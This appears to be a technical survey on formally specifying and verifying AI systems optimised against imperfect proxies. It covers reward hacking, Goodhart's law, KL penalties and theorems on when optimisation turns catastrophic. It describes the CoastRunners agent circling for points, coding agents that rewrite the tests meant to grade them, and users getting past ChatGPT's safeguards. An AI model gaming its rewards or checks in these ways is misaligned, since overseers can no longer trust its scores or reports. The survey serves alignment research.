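# Formal specification and verification of AI systems under strong optimisation

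## Specifications, optimisers and proofs

Formal specification means stating in mathematics or logic what a system must do or never do. Formal verification means proving that the system, as described, meets that specification in every case the proof covers. Engineers already use both on aircraft controllers, robots and medical-device software. AI systems add a difficulty because most of them are produced by optimisation. A procedure adjusts the system until it scores highly on a written objective, which rarely captures everything the designers wanted.

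An early and much-cited case comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. Researchers at OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the racing well enough and trained an agent to maximise it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

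The training procedure had not malfunctioned. DeepMind (2020) calls the points for targets a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn, and explains that they changed which behaviour scored highest. A better learning algorithm would only have found the lagoon more reliably.

### The true objective and its proxy

The *true objective* is what the designers actually want, whether or not anyone can write it down. A *proxy* is the written or learned objective that stands in for it during optimisation. In the boat race, the true objective was a fast finish and the proxy was the score. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a robot that should carry a mug across a room without breaking anything. Its designer writes a formula that penalises slowness, wrong placement and closeness to other objects. The formula is easy to compute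 but leaves out some of what the designer wants.

For current language models, the proxy is often a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, or an automatic check such as a unit test for code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the results of optimising against these proxies, including padded and flattering answers and coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to grade them.

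A toy version of the race lets us define the remaining terms exactly. The boat is in one of three states: on the track, in the lagoon, or finished. On the track, it can race to the finish, earning 10 points for the targets on the way, or turn off into the lagoon, earning nothing. In the lagoon, it can circle for 3 points a step or go back to the track. A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses actions or outputs, and here it is one choice per state. The *reward* is the number attached to each step. A policy's *return* is the sum of its rewards, with a reward that arrives t steps later multiplied by γᵗ, for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Researchers call a problem of this form a Markov decision process.

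With γ = 0.9, racing at once returns 10 points. Turning off and circling for ever returns 0.9 × 3 + 0.9² × 3 + …, which comes to 27, so the best policy under the proxy never finishes. Suppose the true reward is 1 for finishing and 0 for everything else. *Regret* is the true value lost compared with the best available policy. Racing has a true return of 1 and circling has 0, so circling has a regret of 1, the maximum possible in this example.

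With γ = 0.5, the same circling would return 3 points, so the agent would race properly under the same proxy. The points are still badly placed, but an agent that cares little about the future has no reason to exploit the flaw. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar tendency in experiments on small decision problems, where an imperfect proxy did less harm when agents were short-sighted.

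*Reward hacking* means scoring highly on the proxy in a way that fails the true objective. Researchers have disagreed about how to define this precisely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some policy does better than another on the proxy but worse on the true reward. In one of the paper's examples, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, and the proxy counts each clean room as 1. If a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders. If the kitchen is truly worth 3 instead, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen on the proxy (2 against 1) but lower on the true reward (2.5 against 3).

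One bad pair of policies is enough to meet this definition, even if no training run would lead from one to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more lenient definition, which requires the proxy to be reasonable to begin with and counts hacking only when true reward falls below some threshold. A natural threshold is the true reward of the *base policy*, the policy before optimisation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a version in which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

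### Three ways to raise a score

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. At each step, *gradient training* computes how a small change in each parameter would alter the objective, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the objective. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly training, search or selection favours high-scoring behaviour over typical behaviour. For gradient training, the simplest measure of this pressure is the number of steps.

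*Reinforcement learning* suits tasks where nobody can supply the right answer but attempts can be scored. The system acts and receives a reward, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. With neural networks, the algorithm usually does this by gradient steps too. Because steps vary in size, researchers often measure how far the policy has moved from the base policy.

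*Best-of-n sampling* does not change the model's parameters. The operator draws n answers from the base policy, scores each with the proxy and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n = 1 this is the base policy, and optimisation pressure rises with n. Although the method is crude, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that picking the best of 64 answers outperformed reinforcement learning for WebGPT, a question-answering model that browsed the web.

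The usual measure of distance from the base policy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*. For a new policy π and a base policy π₀ it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. It averages, over the outputs of the new policy, the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

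Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work through a case with two outcomes. The base policy outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the proxy gives 1 the higher score. Best-of-n returns 0 only when all n draws are 0, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. For n = 2 it therefore outputs 1 with probability 0.75, and its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.75 log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.5), or about 0.13 nats. For n = 10 the divergence is about 0.685. It can't exceed log 2, about 0.693, because selection can at most make the policy output 1 every time.

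Many papers compute the divergence of best-of-n from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 10 this gives 1.40 nats, twice the true figure in the coin example. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when each output is very improbable and n is not too large, which is common with long texts. By this formula, best-of-n reaches a divergence of 10 nats when n is around 60,000. A policy also has a divergence of 10 nats if it discards everything except a set of outputs that the base policy produces about once in 22,000 draws.

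Reinforcement learning reaches such divergences more easily. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas under best-of-n sampling it grows roughly as log n. Developers often limit the divergence by subtracting a multiple of it from the reward.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get comparable effects, and Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody should use KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. This matters for any rule of the form "stay within so many nats", because a policy can drift a long way in directions unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while using few nats. KL remains standard within a single method. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*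 (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), for example, expresses optimisation pressure as a KL budget. For small decision problems, Karwowski and colleagues instead use e^(−α), a number between 0 and 1, where a larger α makes the trained policy more random.

### What a proof adds to a test

A test runs the system on particular cases, so it can reveal a fault but seldom shows that none remain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and that users got round its safety precautions within a day.

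Tests can be used to estimate a failure rate as well as to pass or fail a system. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, Dalrymple and colleagues accept that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles on the same kind of roads. That is generous, since a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have about a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure. The estimate also no longer holds when conditions change, for instance if other drivers learn to behave more aggressively around such cars.

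A small piece of code might limit a steering command by returning 1 if the input is above 1, −1 if it is below −1, and the input unchanged otherwise. A tester could try a million inputs and find every output between −1 and 1, but a proof covers infinitely many inputs with one line for each of the three branches.

Formal verification extends this kind of reasoning to systems with too many branches to check by hand, usually with a program called a verifier. A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a system that violates the specification. It is *complete* if it can settle every question in its class, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never certifies anything is sound. A sound but incomplete verifier will sometimes return "unknown" for a system that meets the specification, and the engineer must then find a better method or a simpler system.

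Every proof depends on three things, and each can be wrong while the proof's logic is faultless.

A system can provably meet its specification and still not do what its designers wanted. Suppose an engineer proved that the CoastRunners agent would always outscore the average human player. The theorem could be true even while the boat was on fire in the lagoon. Unlike a score, a specification as Dalrymple and colleagues define it must be one that a system can satisfy completely, which leaves nothing further to optimise. The easiest requirements to handle are *safety properties*, which demand that something bad never happens, so any violation shows up in a finite run. How much else an engineer can express depends on the specification language.

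Proofs also rest on a model of the system and its environment. The argument about the steering limiter assumed real numbers, but computer arithmetic has a special value, "not a number", which is neither above 1 nor below −1, so the third branch passes it unchanged to the steering. A *world model* describes the environment by giving a mathematical account of how it responds to the system's actions. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without one, a proof can relate inputs to outputs but not to outcomes, such as whether somebody is injured. Critics object that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a fair but limited reply, since the beliefs may still be false once they are explicit.

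The last dependency is the checker, which is software and can certify a false claim if it has a bug. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the verifier to produce a certificate that others can audit. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but a program small enough for people to inspect can mechanically check each step of a finished proof.

Training that rewards passing a set of tests favours any behaviour that passes them, including behaviour that exploits faults in the tests. Training against a formal checker would likewise favour behaviour that exploits faults in the specification, the model or the checker. A proxy that is accurate on average may be badly wrong in the rare cases that a strong optimiser selects, whereas a limit on its error in every case holds whichever cases are selected.

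## Why small errors matter more under stronger optimisation

Yudkowsky (2009) argued in *Value is Fragile* that getting even one part of human values wrong could leave a future with almost nothing of worth. He imagines a powerful mind that has nearly all of our values but lacks one. Without boredom, it might replay a single highly optimised experience for ever. If it wanted the feeling of discovery but not discovery itself, it would settle for the feeling. If it valued everything except conscious experience, it might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, but not that every omission would be.

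These are thought experiments, and the essay leaves most of the supporting argument to his earlier writing. The error is also small only in the sense that dropping one item barely changes a long list. The resulting objective gives its top score to a world that people would consider nearly worthless.

Garrabrant (2018), in *Optimization Amplifies*, describes a mechanism that needs no assumptions about human values. A random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4 about 0.003 per cent of the time. (Garrabrant's figure of 0.006 per cent also counts draws below −4.) The largest of a million such draws exceeds 4 almost every time. In another of his examples, someone draws numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps the one farthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, replacing 0.499 with 0.501 changes the choice only about 2 per cent of the time. With a million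 numbers, the choice is almost certainly close to 1 when using 0.499 and close to 0 when using 0.501.

Garrabrant concludes that, under strong optimisation, even people who only want to be approximately right need a mathematician's precision. He asks for the kind of understanding that engineers have of steam engines, rather than certainty that a system is safe, which he considers impossible.

In his second example, though, the error changes the behaviour completely but does almost no harm. Someone who wants the number farthest from 0.499 but maximises the distance from 0.501 ends up near 0 instead of near 1. The distance from 0.499 is then 0.499 instead of 0.501, a loss of 0.002.

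### When the error is small on every policy

The loss stays small in that example because the two targets never disagree by much about any number. The same holds in general. Write V(π) for the true value of a policy π and P(π) for its value under the proxy, measured on the same scale. Suppose that the two differ by at most ε on every policy the system could adopt, which is a *uniform error bound*. Let π\* be the policy with the highest true value and π̂ the policy with the highest proxy value. The regret of π̂ splits into three terms:

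V(π\*) − V(π̂) = [V(π\*) − P(π\*)] + [P(π\*) − P(π̂)] + [P(π̂) − V(π̂)].

Each outer bracket is the difference between the two objectives on a single policy, so neither can exceed ε. The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no policy has a higher proxy value than π̂. Maximising the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε of true value.

A case with two policies shows that the bound can't be improved. If one policy is truly worth 0.9 and the other 0.8, and the proxy gives both 0.85, then ε is 0.05. An optimiser may choose the worse policy and lose 0.1, which is 2ε.

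This argument makes no reference to optimisation pressure. If an optimiser finds a policy whose proxy value is only within δ of the maximum, the middle bracket can be as large as δ and the guarantee weakens to 2ε + δ. Under a uniform error bound, optimising harder therefore only improves the guarantee.

Such a bound is hard to establish because it has to hold for every available policy, including strange ones that nobody has thought of. Small errors can also accumulate over time. If a reward is wrong by at most ε at each step, the discounted return can be wrong by up to ε/(1 − γ), and the regret can reach twice that. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step allows a regret of 2.

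### When the error is small only on average

Testing usually supports an *average error bound*, which is weaker than a uniform bound because it limits only the average error on cases drawn from a given distribution. Suppose that a system can bring about any one of a million states, each with a true value between 0 and 1. The proxy is exactly right about all of them but one, which is worth 0 but gets a score of 1, higher than any other state. The average error across the states is one millionth, but the largest error is 1. The uniform bound therefore allows a regret of 2, which gives no protection because regret cannot exceed 1 on this scale.

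Suppose one state in a million is bad, and that state has the highest score. A tester who checks 10,000 states at random finds it with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of finding it would take about three million tests. An optimiser strong enough to find the highest-scoring state will reach the bad state every time.

How much optimisation it takes to find the bad state depends on the method. Best-of-n sampling from the same distribution has no advantage over the tester, since choosing among 10,000 random candidates also finds the bad state about 1 per cent of the time. But a developer may run the tests once, while users run the system thousands of times, and after a thousand uses it would almost certainly have chosen the bad state at least once. Gradient training and planning can do better than random sampling if scores rise steadily towards the bad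 state. If the bad state scores high but everything around it scores low, these methods have no slope to follow and may miss it too.

### What happens in the limit

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to prove when tests of this kind fail. In the model, researchers train an agent until its value function g passes a test of similarity to the human value function f, then release it to optimise the world for g. Both functions give a number to each possible state of the world, with f as the true objective and g as the proxy.

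An *optimiser*, in their definition, takes a target function, a starting distribution over states and a pressure k, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution stays as it was. As k rises, the expected value of the target never falls. As k goes to infinity, the expected value approaches the highest value that the target can take, and nearly all the probability moves to states close to that maximum. Many procedures fit this description. The *Boltzmann optimiser* multiplies the starting probability p(x) of each state by e^(kg(x)) and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

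Ωₖ(x) = p(x) e^(kg(x)) / Σ p(y) e^(kg(y)).

Cross and colleagues call g *catastrophic* for f if, as the pressure goes to infinity, the expected human value falls to the lowest level possible. They call g *η-catastrophic*, a less extreme failure, if the expected human value ends up at or below some level η. Both definitions require this to happen for every optimiser and every starting distribution, so the theorems leave out value functions that lead to ruin under only some optimisers.

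The simplest theorem concerns a world with N states, each valued from 0 to 1. The test requires f and g to differ on at most a fraction β of the states. If people value some states more than others but consider none of them perfect, a catastrophic g can pass the test whenever β is at least 1/N. One such g equals f everywhere except at the worst state, where its value is 1. A β below 1/N would exclude this function, but only by requiring f and g to agree on every state.

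People may also rate some states as perfect, giving them the top value of 1. If m states are perfect and f takes at least three different values, a catastrophic g can pass only when β is at least (m + 1)/N. Much of this improvement comes from the strict definition of catastrophic. If g were wrong only about the worst state and rated it 1, that state would tie with the perfect ones. Some optimisers would still choose the worst state, but g would not count as catastrophic because others would choose a perfect one.

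### The railway junction

Cross and colleagues illustrate the finite case with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight on, at 0.7 if only the second train turns and at 0.4 if only the first one does. If both turn, they crash, which people value at 0. The agent agrees about the first three outcomes but values the crash at 1. It is wrong about one of the four states, so it passes any test with β of at least 1/4.

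Suppose a Boltzmann optimiser starts with the four outcomes equally likely. At a pressure of 1, it multiplies their weights by e^0.9, e^0.7, e^0.4 and e^1, or about 2.46, 2.01, 1.49 and 2.72. The crash then has a probability of 2.72/8.68, or 0.31. The same calculation at other pressures gives the following figures.

| Pressure k | Probability of a crash | Expected human value | Expected human value if the agent had the correct values |
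|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 0.006 | 0.90 |

The error is the same in every row, but the loss it causes, measured by the gap between the last two columns, grows from zero to 0.89. At a pressure of 1, the faulty agent leaves people about as well off as they were at the start. The agent's own expected score rises throughout, from 0.75 to 0.999, so somebody watching only that score would see steady improvement.

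Larger junctions make the test much harder to design. With 20 switches there are about a million configurations, so a test that excludes every catastrophic value function must allow fewer than one disagreement in a million. The pressure needed to reach the bad state grows much more slowly than the number of configurations. Suppose, for simplicity, that people and the agent both value every configuration at 0.9 except for one crash, which people value at 0 and the agent at 1. With 10 switches, the Boltzmann optimiser has an even chance of causing the crash at a pressure of about 69. With 20 switches, the crash is about a thousand times rarer among the configurations, but the pressure needed for an even chance only doubles, to about 139.

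### A world without separate states

The result is even worse when the world varies continuously. Cross and colleagues model such a world as an n-dimensional box, with each dimension running from 0 to 1, and require both value functions to be continuous and to reach both 0 and 1 somewhere. Researchers testing g can draw states from any probability density they like, and g passes if the two functions differ by more than a tolerance α with probability below β. However small α and β are, and whatever people value, some catastrophic g passes.

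The proof again constructs g by altering a copy of f. It first trims the extremes of f by less than the tolerance, so that no state has a value of exactly 0 or 1. It then adds a narrow spike that rises to 1 at a state people value at 0, and a narrow dip to 0 somewhere else so that g uses the whole scale, as the model requires. The spike and the dip can be narrow enough that the chance of a test state landing in either is below any chosen β. The spike still contains the only state where g equals 1, so every optimiser eventually ends up there.

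Continuity does not limit how steep the spike can be. If researchers could also show that neither function changes by more than, say, 10 per unit of distance, a spike from 0 to 1 would need a radius of at least 0.1, and enough tests would find it. This would be easy in one dimension, but in ten dimensions a ball of that radius fills about one four-billionth of the box. A limit on steepness can turn an average error bound into a uniform one, but the number of tests needed rises exponentially with the number of dimensions.

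### Objectives that leave something out

Designers are more likely to leave out something they care about but can't easily measure than to specify an objective with a spike at the worst possible state. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world with several good attributes and limited resources, so having more of one eventually means having less of another. The true objective increases with every attribute, while the proxy depends on only some of them.

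"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could raise its score by reducing an omitted attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on one the proxy counts.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" uses a system that recommends content online as its main example. The system's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best result sets each at 5, for a total of 20. Maximising only revenue and engagement sets those two at about 7.1 and the others at 0, for a total of about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, as the system optimises only those two, true value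 rises at first, then levels off and falls.

Losing the omitted attributes is only sometimes disastrous, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for conditions that guarantee disaster. Their central condition is that, for any level of true value, the feasible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. The condition holds if and only if every proxy that omits an attribute can lead to arbitrarily bad results, provided that some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

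Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition does not capture what makes proxies harmful. His example is a world with two good things, x and y, neither of which can fall below 0. Resources allow only combinations with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True value is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Maximising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If the world starts with 3 of each, true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, true value rises from 4 to 4.25. The condition holds in both cases, but y cannot fall far enough for the guaranteed disaster to follow.

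In another respect, the condition is too strict. It excludes every true objective that has a lowest possible value, because every feasible state is worth at least that much, and the set of feasible states is unbounded if one ignores the floors on each attribute. If Neth replaces x + y with an S-shaped function of x + y that stays between 0 and 1, people still rank all the states in the same order and optimising the proxy still leads to the same state, but the theorem no longer applies.

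Neth proposes a condition that avoids both problems. Some omitted attribute must be above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum must be worse than today's. Optimising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. The condition holds when the world starts with 3 of each good and fails when it starts with 2, as it should. It is easier to check against intuition and doesn't require an unlimited downside. But like the original theorem, it concerns the long run and doesn't show how much optimisation it takes before the harm begins.

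Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss. If the system leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a true gain. People can also revise the proxy at intervals, always including the attributes that currently matter most. Neth objects that both remedies require people to know or control the omitted attributes, which they often left out because they could not measure them.

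### Objectives that weigh things wrongly

Including every attribute that people care about in an agent's objective does not solve the problem. Cross and colleagues consider agents whose value functions increase with every such attribute but may trade the attributes off differently from how people would. If the range of possible outcomes is bounded, an η-catastrophic agent of this kind exists exactly when some efficient outcome has a human value of η or less. An outcome is efficient if no possible outcome has more of one attribute without having less of another. A restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might therefore serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

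In Neth's example, doubling one weight lowers the true value only slightly, while multiplying it by 20 is as bad as ignoring the other good altogether. The proxy 2x + y leads to x ≈ 3.74 and y ≈ 2.74, with a true value of 6.47, compared with a best possible 6.64. The proxy 20x + y also counts both goods, but its maximum is at the same corner as before, with no y at all. The theorem covers weights of any size, so it doesn't show that slightly wrong weights are dangerous.

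A designer might instead hope for a proxy that never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true objective, whatever the weights. The cleaning robot in Skalse and colleagues' example seemed to have such a proxy when a clean kitchen was truly worth 2.

This agreement fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is truly worth 1. Cleaning only the kitchen with probability 0.6, and doing nothing otherwise, scores 0.6 on the proxy but is truly worth 1.2. In general, an expected score is a weighted sum of how often each outcome occurs. If two objectives weigh the outcomes in different proportions, and a policy can adjust each frequency freely, some adjustment will raise one score and lower the other. Cross and colleagues summarise Skalse and colleagues as finding that essentially no unhackable pairs of reward functions exist. This result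 rules out a perfect proxy but doesn't establish how large the losses are, and the 2ε bound can hold for a proxy that is hackable in this sense.

### Whether training would produce such a proxy

The main objection to all of these theorems is that they show only that bad proxies exist, and training might never produce one. Cross and colleagues concede this, describing the spiked function in their proof as not particularly natural. They expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people.

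Estimating the probability of a catastrophe would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training might produce. Cross and colleagues suggest one that favours simple functions, since there is some evidence that machine learning does so. A function with an isolated spike would then be less probable. However, simplicity depends on the language used to describe the function, and they point out that the choice of language can make any given function's probability arbitrarily large or small. A useful estimate would need facts about how training works.

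At the junction, the harm from an error depends heavily on which outcome it affects. Suppose that the agent wrongly gives a value of 1 to one outcome picked at random, instead of always to the crash. Strong optimisation would then be equally likely to produce each of the four outcomes. The expected human value would be 0.50, the same as setting the switches blindly, though people would avoid the crash three times in four. In the world with a million states, an error placed at random would almost never do any harm if all but one of the states were fine, but would almost always be disastrous if nearly all of them were bad.

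Yudkowsky's argument assumes something close to that last case. He expects a future not guided by human values to be dull and worthless, not merely different from what people would have chosen. Someone who thinks most futures an AI system could bring about would be tolerable has much less reason to fear an error at a random point, but should still worry about errors that favour bad outcomes.

The existence theorems show that researchers cannot rule out catastrophe under unlimited optimisation if all they know about an agent is that it passed a test of the kind Cross and colleagues describe. Cross and colleagues therefore favour designs that limit optimisation pressure, such as quantilisers, which choose at random among the highest-scoring actions. There is evidence that the problem also occurs outside specially constructed functions. Neth points to experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which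 the quality of a language model's answers rose and then fell as optimisation against a learned reward model continued. How soon such a decline begins and how far it goes depend on the distribution of the proxy's errors.

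## When more optimisation helps and when it harms

An optimiser that searches for high proxy scores will find outputs that are truly good, outputs that the proxy overrates, or a mixture of the two. To work out the mixture, researchers write the proxy score of an output as

U = V + X,

where V is its true value and X is the proxy's error. Worst-case theorems allow almost any error. Given a distribution for X, one can calculate what to expect instead.

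### Light and heavy tails

Whether more optimisation helps or harms depends largely on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every s > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, such as one in which the probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x³. Normal and exponential distributions are *light-tailed*.

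El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model optimisation as keeping only the candidates with the highest proxy scores. The table below applies their approach to a true value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with an independent error. The paper analyses exponential and power-law errors in this setting, and the table adds a normal column for comparison. In every column, the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the correlation between proxy and true value is 0.94.

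| Candidates kept | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, exponential error | Average true value, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Top one in a million | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

A developer who kept the top tenth of candidates by proxy score would see almost no difference between proxies with normal, exponential and power-law error. Under stronger selection, true value keeps rising with normal error, stays level with exponential error and falls back towards its starting point with power-law error.

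A poor output needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same score. If the threshold is 10, an output worth 1 needs an error of at least 9 and a worthless one needs an error of at least 10. Under the power law, an error of at least 10 is still 73 per cent as likely as one of at least 9, so true value hardly affects which outputs pass. Under a normal distribution, an error of at least 10 standard deviations is about 15,000 times rarer than one of at least 9, so good outputs are much more likely to pass. With exponential error, the good output's advantage is the same at every threshold above 1.

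Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a *weak* form, in which the correlation between proxy and true value among the top scorers approaches zero, from a *strong* form, in which it becomes negative. In this example, exponential error produces the weak form and power-law error produces the strong one. The strong form is less harmful here than it sounds, because true value only returns to the average it would have without optimisation.

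If true value is heavy-tailed too, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, a very high score is good evidence of a very good output. When errors have the heavier tail, the harm may appear only under very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical examples, the strong form began only when selection reached about the top one in four million.

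### What a KL penalty can do

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. In that case, for any proxy score, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy reaches that score within that divergence.

Their proof constructs the policy. Choose a high score t and raise the total probability of all outputs scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. Leave the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. The boosted outputs score more than t and appear with probability c/t, so they add at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly

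(c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(U > t)].

Suppose the base policy exceeds a score of t with probability 1/t³, and let c = 10. At t = 1,000, the new policy produces a boosted output once in 100 attempts and has a divergence of about 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it does so once in 100,000 attempts, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. The average proxy score rises by about 15 in both cases. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, the logarithm in the divergence would grow in proportion to t and the divergence would approach 10 nats, so large gains in score would no longer be possible with almost no divergence.

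The construction works for language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of finished texts corresponds to some way of choosing tokens (words or parts of words) one at a time.

If true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base policy cannot have a much higher average true value. Kwa and colleagues use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* for cases where the proxy score goes to infinity while true value is no better than before training. The name is rather strong, because a policy that nearly always behaves like the base policy may do no worse than it. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the proxy score and the divergence from the base policy, so true value could still improve.

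Optimisation gives a much better result when the error is light-tailed and independent of true value. The policy that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence is a Boltzmann optimiser with a pressure of 1/β. Since the reward U is the sum of true value V and error X, the policy's weighting factor e^(U/β) equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the error factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, which is the same as if the designers had optimised true value directly with the same penalty.

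Kwa and colleagues prove that true value, V, then rises without limit as the penalty on divergence shrinks, provided that V has no upper limit. The proof holds for every penalty only if the tail of the error, X, is lighter than exponential, as a normal tail is. The error still reduces the gain in V, because the policy uses part of its divergence to raise X. If V and X are normal with equal variances, it uses half of its divergence this way.

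Limiting the range of the error also helps, but only close to the base policy. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, considers a proxy whose error lies within an interval of width M. The average error can change by at most M√(KL/2), where KL is the policy's divergence from the base. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, M is at most 2, so a divergence of 0.02 nats limits the change to 0.2. At 10 nats the formula gives a limit of 4.5, which provides no guarantee because the average error can't change by more than 2 anyway.

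### When the error depends on the true value

In practice, a proxy's errors are unlikely to be independent of true value. A proxy may score excellent answers more accurately than mediocre ones, or be most likely to overrate bad answers. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero except for outputs worth between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value, but almost all of the very highest scores still come from the middle band, so selecting them cannot raise average true value much above 1.

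El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case. The error again averages zero at every level of true value, and its variance is constant across levels, but its tail is heavier for worse outputs. As selection grows stronger, average true value falls without limit. Checking only the mean and variance of the error would not reveal the problem.

They also simulate a simple recommender system whose users grow attached to what they have already seen, an effect the proxy underestimates. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between proxy and true value was 0.8, but the version with the highest proxy score had a true value of only 986, compared with about 56,500 for the best version. The example is artificial, as they acknowledge, but it shows how a system that changes its users can create large errors that a fixed set of test data would miss.

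Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases without assuming independence. In one, true value and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among outputs scoring above a high threshold m, average true value is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If true value varies more than the error, this always rises with m. They call the result *benign* because true value keeps improving even though its correlation with the proxy among top scorers goes to zero. This doesn't hold for every light-tailed error. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −m/4, so harder selection lowers true value. However, such a proxy is negatively correlated with true value even before selection, so an ordinary test should expose it.

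In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when true value is lowest. True value then falls to its minimum of zero, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call the strong form, using a stricter definition than the one based on correlation. It also falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Raising a high threshold tenfold cuts average true value by a factor of about 100 if the density of the error falls as 1/x³, and by a factor of about 1,000 if it falls as 1/x⁴. With independent errors, a lighter tail does less harm, so the tail of the error is not enough to predict the result.

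### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but few people would use random tokens as a base policy.

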